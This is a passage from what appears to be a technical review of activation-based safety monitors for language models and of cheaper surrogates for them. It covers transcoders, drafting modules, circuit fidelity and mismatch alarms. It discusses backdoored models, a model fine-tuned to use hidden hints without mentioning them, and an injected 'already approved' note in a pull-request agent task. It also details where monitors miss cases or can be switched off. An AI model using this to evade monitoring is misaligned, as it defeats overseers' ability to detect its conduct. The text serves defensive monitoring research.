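Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, with Mistral 7B as the host. For each kind, they had GPT-4.1 write 150 harmful conversations, 50 of them for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, and it flagged under 1% of the harmless conversations. A classifier trained to recognize the nine categories directly from the same kind of activations had an AUROC of 0.97, but it flagged 7% of the harmless conversations overall and 35% of those related to phishing. Using separate elements evidently helped GAVEL distinguish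 misuse from harmless conversations about the same subject.

On ordinary conversations, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the category classifier. In a sample from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, GAVEL flagged 8.8% and the classifier flagged 3%. In a sample of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the classifier almost none. Because harm is rare, nearly all alerts at a rate of 8.8% would be false. GAVEL's false positive rate also varied between experiments. For online shopping scams, it was 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the test of which activations to read.

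GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, so the main results may partly reflect its style. Three outside datasets provide a check on this. An automated tool wrote new elements and rules for them. Recall was 97% for political risk, 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech, and 76% for phishing. Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false positive rates for these tests.

The rules and example sentences are plain text, so they can move between hosts, but the detector, like a probe, must be retrained for each one. The same material also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, though smaller or weaker hosts sometimes gave noisier activations. Detectors trained on English sentences transferred well to other languages. Across four kinds of misuse, recall was 95–97% in Spanish and 86–98% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 2%.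 A surrogate that depends on English words would not transfer in this way. The detector adds 0.21 ms per token to the host's 31.8 ms and uses about 150 MB of GPU memory.

Given only the text and the definitions behind the rules, GPT-4 matched GAVEL's average recall of 94% when the harm was not disguised. This suggests that small text classifiers might be able to detect many of the elements without changes to the rules. However, misses would compound, as they do in a two-stage monitor. If a rule needed three elements and each was caught 95% of the time, the rule would catch only 86% of cases, assuming the misses were independent.

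Some elements are harder to recover from text when the host has a hidden instruction. In another test, the host had instructions to promote a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations with a 1% false positive rate, and GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives.

### Editing and maintaining rules

A rule can be readable and still be too broad. When GPT-4 had the definitions for election propaganda, it flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections. Without them it flagged none, but it caught only 66% of the propaganda instead of 85%. The rule in the table above covers any content about electoral politics, so a neutral summary of a candidate's views would match it. GAVEL flagged only 1% of the same harmless conversations, which must be due to how its detectors respond, since the rule is so broad. Someone therefore has to test each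 element on realistic harmless traffic as well as audit the rules.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compare their rules to those that security teams share for detecting malware and network intrusions. When the elements already exist, an operator can adopt a published rule or combine the elements in a new way without retraining anything. Adding a new element requires more example sentences, another round of training and new thresholds.

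None of the 23 elements covers what the coding agent did. Its operator would need a rule like "sending a file AND private data AND NOT approved destination", with new detectors for at least the first and last elements. If elements stay on record for the whole session, one early mention of an approved server would switch the rule off for every later call. Checking each tool call separately would fix that, but the rule would then miss private data that the agent read earlier but didn't name in the call.

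## Transcoders and other substitutes for layers

A transcoder imitates an MLP in the host model, but it rarely needs fewer operations than that MLP. If it did, an operator could replace the MLP with it and get readable features along with a faster model.

### What a transcoder saves

If the host's activation vectors have d entries, a standard MLP expands each vector to 4d entries and then reduces it to d again. Its two matrices hold 8d² weights, so it performs about 16d² operations per token. The encoder of a transcoder with m features performs 2dm. The decoder adds little, because it handles only the few active features. A transcoder therefore saves computation only if

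2dm < 16d², or m < 8d

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has vectors of 4,096 entries, so the limit is 32,768 features per layer. Its MLPs, like most newer ones, have a third matrix, which raises the limit slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for this model with 32,768 features per layer, which is close to break-even. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used public transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on the Qwen3 family. For Qwen3-8B, their encoders need about five times as many operations as a standard MLP of that width.

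Cross-layer transcoders also take up a lot of memory, because each layer's features have a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so its transcoder needs 666 decoders with 134 million weights each. With the encoders, the transcoder has about 94 billion weights, more than eleven times as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

The host model has to run up to the transcoder's layer anyway, so an operator who only wants to read the features keeps the original MLP and runs the transcoder's encoder alongside it.

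The main gain is legibility. Dunefsky and colleagues show that when one transcoder feature, A, influences a later one, B, at the same token, its direct contribution is

a × (decoder vector of A · encoder vector of B)

Only a, the activation of A, depends on the text, since the product in brackets is fixed after training. If that product is 0.3 for a feature that detects settings files and the "sharing credentials" feature, an activation of 2 in the first adds 0.6 to the second. Before the agent has written anything, an operator can therefore list the features that increase "sharing credentials". This isn't possible with an SAE, because one feature's influence on another passes through the MLP and changes with the input. Transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder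 features and 38 SAE features.

Mao and colleagues used transcoder features to diagnose agents that store facts about a user between sessions. When such an agent gives a wrong answer, it may have extracted the fact badly, mishandled the stored copy or misread it later. Based on which groups of features were active, their tool identified the faulty stage in 76.2% of failures. That was clearly better than a supervised probe (67.4%), but just slightly better than a language model that read only the agent's written record (73.1%).

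### Predictors built for speed

Engineers who want faster models build component surrogates that are much smaller than transcoders and are not designed to be readable. Deja Vu, a 2023 system, uses small predictors to estimate which neurons and attention heads matter for the current input, and the host model skips the others. *RoShift* (2026) lists several successors that predict these using low-precision copies of the activations and weights. *SVDP* (2026) describes a predictor that needs no training.

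Skipping neurons is safest in models that use ReLU, where more than 90% of the neurons can be exactly zero. Newer models seldom produce exact zeros, so skipping neurons in them means dropping small values and losing some quality. *NeuroPrefetcher*, which predicts the active neurons of all later layers from layer 0, kept 92–96% of the original model's accuracy. On a device with too little memory for the whole model, it ran 7.9 to 12 times as fast as llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. Much of this speedup comes from loading only the weights of newly active neurons, since about 82–85% of the host model's active neurons stay active from one token to the next.

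Such a predictor needs little compute partly because its task is easy. Predicting which weights to load is much coarser than predicting whether "sharing credentials" is active, and a wrong guess about one neuron usually does little harm.

EAGLE (2024), a drafting module for speculative decoding, comes closer to what a monitor would need because it predicts the host's next activation vector. As *EntMTP* (2026) explains, the host's own output layer then turns that vector into a token. Training reduces the difference between the predicted vector and the real one.

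*SEED* (2026) points out a weakness in this design. The module trains only on the host's real vectors, but in use, once it has drafted beyond the last checked token, it has to continue from its own predictions. One poor prediction then makes the next input unlike anything it saw in training. EAGLE-3, a successor, reduces the problem by having the module continue from its own predictions during training too. It also reads vectors from several depths of the host and learns to match the host's next-token probabilities. DFlash, which *Next Token or Vector?* (2026) lists among the current methods, drafts a whole block of tokens at once. According to *NarrowSpec* (2026), a DFlash module for Qwen3-8B has about 1.05 billion trainable weights at the host's full width and 270 million at a quarter of it. Even the smaller one is roughly 50 times the size of seq2feature.

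Speculative decoding can tolerate bad predictions because the host checks every drafted token, so a mistake slows generation but doesn't change the text. A monitor that acted on predicted activations would lack this protection. An operator could check its alarms against the real readout, as in a two-stage monitor, but this would correct false alarms, not misses.

Drafting modules carry information that monitors can use. In their work on speculative probing, Zhang and colleagues attached classifiers to these modules and tested whether they could detect when a user's message contradicted the system prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, their classifier was right about 90% of the time, compared with 93% for a probe that scores every position in a middle layer and 80% for a probe on the last token's final vector. But the drafting module takes the host's activations as input, so an operator without access to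 the host can't use it.

### What replacement layers miss

Dunefsky and colleagues test a transcoder by measuring how well the host predicts the next token over a large body of text, swapping the transcoder in for one MLP, and measuring again. Zhuo and colleagues also measure the error at the layer itself, as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

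Here y is the MLP's real output, ŷ is the transcoder's, and ȳ is the MLP's average output. The FVU is 0 if the transcoder matches the MLP exactly and 1 if it always outputs ȳ.

Their best transcoder for Qwen3-8B left 27% of the variance unexplained, averaged over all layers. In a version with the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. Allocating more of the transcoder's features to the middle layers reduced the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Safety probes often read these middle layers, where the transcoder is least accurate.

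Transcoder error falls slowly as the number of features, m, increases. Zhuo and colleagues found that the error is proportional to m^−0.16, so doubling the number of features reduces it by about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, and the encoder would need about 76 times as many operations as a standard MLP. This is a rough extrapolation, because they measured the trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 features.

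These are errors in single layers, each given the host's real activations. When transcoders replace every MLP, each one receives input that the earlier ones have already distorted. Ameisen and colleagues did this in an 18-layer model, leaving the attention sublayers as they were. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the test included only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, small errors add up quickly. If replacing each of the model's 17 MLPs independently left 96% of next tokens unchanged, replacing them all would leave only 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, unchanged.

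Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back in when they study a particular prompt, which makes the outputs match the host's exactly. Computing that error requires the host's real MLP outputs, so a surrogate meant to run without them can't use the correction.

Zhuo and colleagues show the same accumulation in another way. They trace how strongly each part of a replacement model influences its prediction, counting every layer's leftover error as a separate source. At a typical step, 90% of the influence came from features or input tokens rather than errors, but only 62% of the influence on the final prediction could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error. An operator who explained an alarm by following transcoder features would, on average, leave more than a third of that influence unexplained.

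### Matching a layer and matching the model

A substitute can copy a layer's output less accurately than another and still preserve more of the host's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler substitute that keeps only the MLP's strongest neurons at each token and sets the others to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the simpler substitute worked badly until they trained one linear map to correct its output. The host's next-token probabilities then stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the error at the layer was still much larger. Part of what a transcoder reproduces must therefore have little effect on what the host writes.

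Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons matched or beat transcoder features as inputs for simple classifiers on all eight transcoders they tested. This suggests that an operator with access to the host could monitor its neurons directly, with almost no extra computation, since the host computes them anyway. Transcoders were better at fine distinctions. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether each really fired on the phrase. The transcoder feature did in 76% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. A monitor that has to distinguish "private key" from "arrow key" might therefore need the transcoder.

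The features a transcoder learns also depend heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,768 features, about 30% of the features in one transcoder had a close match in the other. With about a million features, 2% did. About three-quarters of the matched features corresponded to single neurons at the smaller size, and about half did at the larger size. After retraining, a "sharing credentials" feature may have no counterpart in the new transcoder, and an operator would then need to rewrite any rule that depends on it.

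What a substitute learns to match also affects how it copes with unfamiliar text. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, replaced two neighbouring layers of Qwen3-1.7B with one simple step:

h → h + Wh + b

They trained only the matrix W and the vector b. They trained one version to reproduce the output vectors of the two skipped layers, and the other to make the whole model predict the next token well, whatever vectors that required. Both versions learned from the same Wikipedia articles for the same number of steps, at three places in the model and with three random orderings of the data.

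On new Wikipedia text, the version trained on next tokens did better in all nine comparisons, although it copied the skipped layers less closely. It gave the correct token about 21% more probability on average. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, it did worse in all nine comparisons, and worse than a model with the two layers deleted. Yu and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in GPT-2 at all five places they tested.

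So a close local match was a poor guide to quality on familiar text and a better one on unfamiliar text. An operator faces a similar choice when training a surrogate for a probe. Adding labels for real harm may correct the probe's mistakes, but the correction could fail on traffic from a new source, where a closer copy of the probe would do better. This is only an analogy, since the substitutes were linear maps in general-purpose models, and those in the Qwen3 test were trained on 21 articles. The closer copy was not a safe choice either, because every substitute did worse on LAMBADA than the full Qwen3 model.

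Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a more general problem: a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, so it is hard to use one to predict how the host will behave on text unlike the text already studied. The toy models of memorised points and collapsed steps show how such predictions can fail.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

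Averages can hide a disagreement that matters more to a monitor than any of these. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, which are small parts of a model that researchers have identified as responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with uninformative values, such as averages over other prompts, and run the model. If the answers stay the same, they take the circuit to explain the behaviour.

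The main task was to complete sentences like "Katie and Vanessa went to the park, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here Katie. GPT-2 small got only 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
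|---|---|---|
| 26 attention heads, chosen by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automatic), 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automatic), 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automatic), about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

GPT-2 rarely makes errors, so the hand-made circuit agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. But when GPT-2 picks the wrong name, the circuit picks the right one 85% of the time. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 does the task but leaves out most of what causes its errors. The automatic methods had the same problem, even though they aimed to match GPT-2's full output probabilities and gave no reward for correct answers.

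The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. On a set of science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in a Gemma model, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections kept 80% of the right answers and only 54% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half of the weight in the search for a name-completion circuit raised agreement on errors from 9% to 37%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 99% to 91%. Models also tend to choose wrong answers by a narrow margin, so any disturbance can change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers chosen by equal margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but gaps remained for every name-completion circuit.

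The exceptions included a circuit for a task about documenting Python functions, which reproduced 69% of a small model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. It wasn't biased towards correct answers, but it didn't reproduce either very well.

To find what the hand-made circuit had left out, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41%. Nudging the original circuit towards the repeated name, by enough to cause the same loss on correct answers, raised it to only 20%.

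The restored parts also show where many of the errors came from. One group of heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have carried for the word "snack", the extended circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. GPT-2's choice between two names sometimes depends on whether someone gives a bone or a snack, which should be irrelevant. A search for only the parts that produce correct answers would have left those heads out.

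A safety monitor is needed for the cases where the host goes wrong. Suppose the coding agent asks for permission before sending private files in 99% of cases and forgets in the other 1%. A surrogate for the part of the agent that makes this decision could learn the rule "ask first". It would then agree with the original 99% of the time but miss every case where the agent forgot. An operator should therefore follow Zhang and colleagues' advice for circuits and measure agreement separately on the host's mistakes. A random sample of 10,000 cases would contain fewer than 90 mistakes at an error rate like GPT-2's.

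We can only infer whether trained surrogates share this weakness. A circuit is a piece of the original model with the rest switched off, while a surrogate is a new model that can learn from the host's errors if its training data contains them. In distillation experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, having a teacher raised agreement more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers, which suggests that surrogates may not share the weakness. But those teachers classified images, sound and text, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a surrogate for a safety readout.

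### Mismatch as an alarm

An operator can also put a surrogate's failures to use. If the surrogate has learned only from normal behaviour, a large difference between its prediction and the component's real output suggests that the host is computing something new. A simple alarm score is

‖y − ŷ‖² / usual error on normal text

A score near 1 is ordinary, and a high score should be investigated. This method saves no computation, because both the host and the surrogate have to run, but the operator needs no examples of harm. The surrogate must be good enough to predict ordinary behaviour but not so flexible that it also predicts abnormal behaviour, so a perfect copy would be useless for this purpose.

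*TMT* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots and may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A small network takes the activations H at layer ℓ and predicts how the next layer will change them:

Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

Dividing by σ_ℓ, the usual size of the change at that layer, makes the layers comparable. The network learns only from clean runs, and its prediction error on a new input is the alarm score.

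In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar tried a similar alarm on a language model with a known fault. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 1B to use answer hints hidden in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The copy got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. They then took Google DeepMind's cross-layer transcoders, which were trained on the original Gemma, and ran them on the copy. Wherever the transcoders reconstructed the copy's activations worse than the original's, the fine-tuning had presumably added new computation.

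The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features that had been inactive in the original model were active on every prompt tested. The alarm could therefore detect a change and roughly locate it, but not identify it. Fine-tuning had also changed harmless things, such as the format of the answers, and the part of the mismatch specific to hints was about a tenth of the total. With a threshold low enough to catch the use of a hint, the alarm would go off on practically everything the altered model wrote.

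Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of mismatch was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model had learned a general way of concealing hints. But most of the mismatch was unrelated to hints, and that part alone would make the two patterns look alike.

One remedy is to remove the harmless differences first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), as its title suggests, uses fine-tuning to bring two models' activations into line, then treats the remaining mismatch as the signal. Across eight models with planted backdoors, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the baseline. They also scored higher than prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. However, the test prompts included the triggers, and an operator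 looking for an unknown backdoor can't count on having such prompts.

An operator who updates the coding agent every month would have to repeat this matching for each version. Otherwise, the first alarm after an update would most likely mean only that the agent had changed.

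## Does a monitor need the original activations?

A text-only surrogate doesn't receive the activations from the run it is monitoring, so it loses any information they add to the text. Suppose a customer's message mentions in passing that an outside server is approved, and the coding agent then sends the settings file there. The operator wants to know whether the agent would have sent it without that remark. The transcript contains the remark and the tool call, but the host's activations might also show how much the remark influenced the agent.

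### Did the hint change the answer?

Oldfield and colleagues built their October 2026 experiments around this kind of question. Their host models read anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and answered A for yes or B for no, with no written reasoning. Each host answered once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, in which the user gave an opinion. If q* is the hinted answer, q the answer with the hint and q_c the answer without it, the label is

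y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*

y = 0 if q = q* and q_c = q*

The experiments included only runs in which the host gave the hinted answer, so the monitor has to work out whether the hint was the reason. It was the reason in 19–30% of these runs, depending on the host.

In a second task, an agent fetches a pull request (a proposed change to some code) and accepts or rejects it. The fetched data includes an injected note saying that a human has already approved the change and that the agent should accept it. The monitor has to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note.

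The monitor is the host itself with small trained additions, called LoRA adapters, that switch on only after the conversation ends. For an input vector h, an adapted part of the host computes

h′ = (W + m (α/R) BA) h

W is the host's own weight matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. Their width r and the scale α are both 1. The switch m is 0 during the conversation, so the host processes it as usual, and 1 afterwards, when the host receives a follow-up question, such as whether its answer would have changed without the hint. The adapted model can use what the host stored about the conversation at every layer, so a poor score can't be due to reading the wrong layer, as it could with an ordinary probe.

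The injected-vector test mentioned earlier used such a monitor. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token in some runs and subtracted it in others, and the monitor learned to report which they had done. Both changes disturb the host equally, so detecting a disturbance would not have been enough to tell them apart.

### Replaying the conversation

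They then trained the same kind of monitor on three altered runs, each time to predict what the host had done in the original run. In the paraphrased control, another model reworded the prompt. The serialized control put the whole conversation, word for word, into a single user message, with tags marking who wrote what. The last control replayed the conversation exactly, after a system prompt explaining that it was a replay. The table gives the AUROC on the forum task, averaged over five training runs.

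| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Host's own reply, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

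The native activations gave the best result on every host, but only slightly. Their largest advantage over the best control was 0.014, on Qwen3-32B. This means that out of 1,000 pairs, each with one case where the hint mattered and one where it didn't, the native monitor ranked about 14 more correctly. On Gemma 4 12B the advantage was 0.004, which is within the margin of error. Training made far more difference than native access, since the untrained hosts performed poorly when judging their own answers.

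Paraphrasing did much more damage, probably because it changed the host's behaviour as well as the words. For 17% of Qwen3-14B's test cases, the hint changed the model's answer under one wording but not the other. In these cases, a monitor given the paraphrase is judging a run whose correct label differs from the original's. An operator who trains a surrogate on summaries or cleaned-up logs could have the same problem.

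All the predictors did worse on these wording-sensitive cases, even when they read the original wording, but the native monitor stayed ahead on every host, often by more than in the full test. This advantage matters for security because people who write prompt injections try many wordings until one works, so successful attacks may include an unusually large share of cases in which a small change of wording would have changed the outcome.

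The answer margin is the simplest readout in the table. It is a single number from the original run:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

If the host gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the margin is −0.2. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.6. A host that barely preferred the hinted answer is more likely to have chosen differently without the hint. Some closed models return the probabilities of likely next words, so an operator could sometimes compute the margin without access to activations. However, the margin is unreliable. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on the wording-sensitive cases than on the rest. On the pull-request task, it scored only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, against 0.94 for the native monitor. For Gemma 4 12B, it scored 0.82 and the native monitor 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive. Gemma's native monitor also had less than half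 as much training data as any other monitor in the study.

The native monitor also did better than the controls on Qwen3-14B when the host had not yet seen the hint. In this version, the monitor read the neutral run, then received the hint and predicted whether it would have changed the host's answer. The native monitor's advantage therefore doesn't come only from reading the host's activations as it responds to a hint. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know its source.

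For an operator who wants a low-compute surrogate, the study's main limit is that every control ran the text through the host's own weights again. As theory predicts, this second run could mostly replace the original, but it saves no computation. None of the monitors was a small outside model, so the experiments don't show how well one would have done.

### Predictors without the host's weights

Other researchers have tested outside models, usually to find out whether a language model has information about itself that an observer couldn't get. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the name "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model used to interpret itself can reach internal variables that an observer of its behaviour can't reliably recover. If the hypothesis is false for some behaviour, a surrogate should do almost as well on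 that behaviour without the host's weights, provided it is capable enough in other ways.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested it on odd behaviour, mostly from real conversations. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Each experiment yields a claim that an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They counted the claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it did so by at most 15.

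Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to judge about 24,000 claims about their own behaviour, and separate copies were trained on the same number of claims about the other model. On new claims about either model, the copy of the other model did as well as the model trained on its own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the transcript, did about as well as any of them or slightly better. Having the host's weights therefore gave no visible advantage. But the outside predictors had at least as much capacity as the host, whereas a low-compute surrogate would have less.

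Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 tools for reading Gemma's activations. Opus's AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. The AUROC of another predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

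For this task, even a perfect copy of these readouts would have added nothing to the transcript. But the same kinds of tools have helped in tests where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. In those tests, the behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. A surrogate might be useful if it could learn to report such concepts.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to a reference description, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The gap was much wider when the models described whole activation vectors. Llama 3.1 8B then scored about 50 on a measure of how well the descriptions predicted activations, and Qwen3-8B scored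 about 21. Llama 3.1 70B, a far more capable model, scored 34 on that test even after extra training to align its activations with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

However, Llama 3 8B, the host's predecessor, did about as well as the host on both tests. Being the same model seems to matter less than having similar internal representations. The explainers received the host's vectors directly, and an unrelated model must first learn to interpret them. A text-only surrogate receives no vectors, so it doesn't have this problem.

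Li and colleagues' results on another task conflict more directly with the August 2026 results. A model had to predict how the host's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, and the host had an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models but found no advantage, and they are unsure why. Such advantages may be fragile, or a wide range of behaviours may take so much data to learn that a small advantage hasn't yet appeared. If the second explanation is right, a surrogate for one narrow readout could be at a greater disadvantage than their null result suggests.

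Some of what a host can reveal about itself also appears in its text. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictors anticipated a model's behaviour better after reading its own explanation of an answer than after reading one from a different model that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which wrote no separate reasoning. A text surrogate could read such explanations too, if the operator were willing to use the host's compute to generate them.

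### When two models disagree

Predictors that don't read the host's activations can look better than they are because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, from the question alone. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

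On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations generally predicted a model's correctness as well as probes on its own. The exception was Gemma 2 9B on factual questions, where its own activations worked slightly better. Gemma's activations were also the best outside predictors of the other models' correctness. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so an outside probe could do well by detecting whether the model supplying its activations would succeed.

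Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage. Adding a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to the outside predictors still left the three original models with advantages of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual datasets. The advantage began around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which would fit a signal from the model's attempt to recall a fact. There was no advantage on mathematical questions, and on one set of school-level problems the outside probes did better in most layers.

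The selection probably exaggerates the benefit of native access in ordinary use, because it keeps only the questions on which the outside model's own success is misleading. But those are the questions that matter to an operator who wants to know about one particular host. If most coding agents would refuse to send a password to an unknown server but this one would send it, a surrogate that has learned how agents usually behave will be wrong about this agent.

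Much of the signal on factual questions was also quite simple. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the host's activations kept 54–75% of their advantage over chance. A model is more likely to be right about familiar subjects, and a small text classifier might learn which subjects those are. On the school-level problems, the same change reduced the probes to chance. Those problems mention savings accounts and dollar amounts, but their difficulty lies in the calculation. The probes still read a large model's activations in both tests, so the results don't show how much a small classifier could have recovered from the lists.

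Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used very simple classifiers to re-examine experiments in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. In one case the labels came from splitting the activations into two groups along their main direction of variation. A linear classifier that saw only the average of the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels as well as the model did, or better. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

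In another case, the labels sorted the strength of each of two competing beliefs into one of three groups. For example, the model had learned that France's capital is Paris, but a text in the prompt said it was Rome. A classifier that saw only the word vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models themselves.

Since the labels were readings of activations, these classifiers were in effect tiny text-only surrogates, and their accuracy measured their fidelity. An accuracy of 50–57% with three options is poor fidelity. The classifiers matched the models' reports about their activations, which is much easier than matching the activations themselves. An operator shouldn't benchmark a surrogate against a host's untrained self-reports when the real readout is available.

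### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

The best evidence that activations contain information that text-based monitors miss comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models whose training in mathematical reasoning had weakened their refusals of harmful requests. Given such a request, a model might write that it is illegal, then plan an answer, and finally either refuse or comply. The monitors had to predict whether it would refuse or comply, using either the written reasoning or the accompanying activations.

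Chan and colleagues compared a linear probe with text monitors on three sets of harmful requests. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for identifying the safe responses of a host model with 7 billion parameters.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the usual rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
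| ModernBERT, trained on the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Each benchmark's own harm classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Linear probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

In a smaller test with 100 training examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who studied the labelled examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could also predict a response that came up to 50 sentences later.

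The probe's advantage was less clear when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A harm classifier applied paragraph by paragraph scored 61 on one of the other hosts, against 54 for the probe, and the two were about level on another. Part of the gap in F1 may therefore come from the threshold used for each monitor to separate safe from unsafe.

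Most of the text monitors also had a slightly different task from the probe's. They classified whether the reasoning looked harmful, while the probe was trained to predict what this host does after such reasoning. ModernBERT, the text monitor most like a small surrogate, was trained on the host's actual outcomes, but the benchmarks contain only 200 to 450 requests each. The probe started from features the host had already computed, whereas ModernBERT had to learn the equivalent from these few requests. Chan and colleagues didn't train a text classifier on the probe's scores, which would have supplied far more examples, or feed the same reasoning to a different large model and probe that model's activations. Their results therefore can't separate the value of the native activations from the value of having any large model process the text.

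The two tests also differ in whether the host had already answered. The transcript in Oldfield and colleagues' main test included the host's answer. In the reasoning test with hints, the host had yet to answer, and the text contained conflicting evidence about what it would say. A monitor that reads only the text has to predict how this host will resolve the conflict, while the activations may already reflect the answer.

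### The same words from two models

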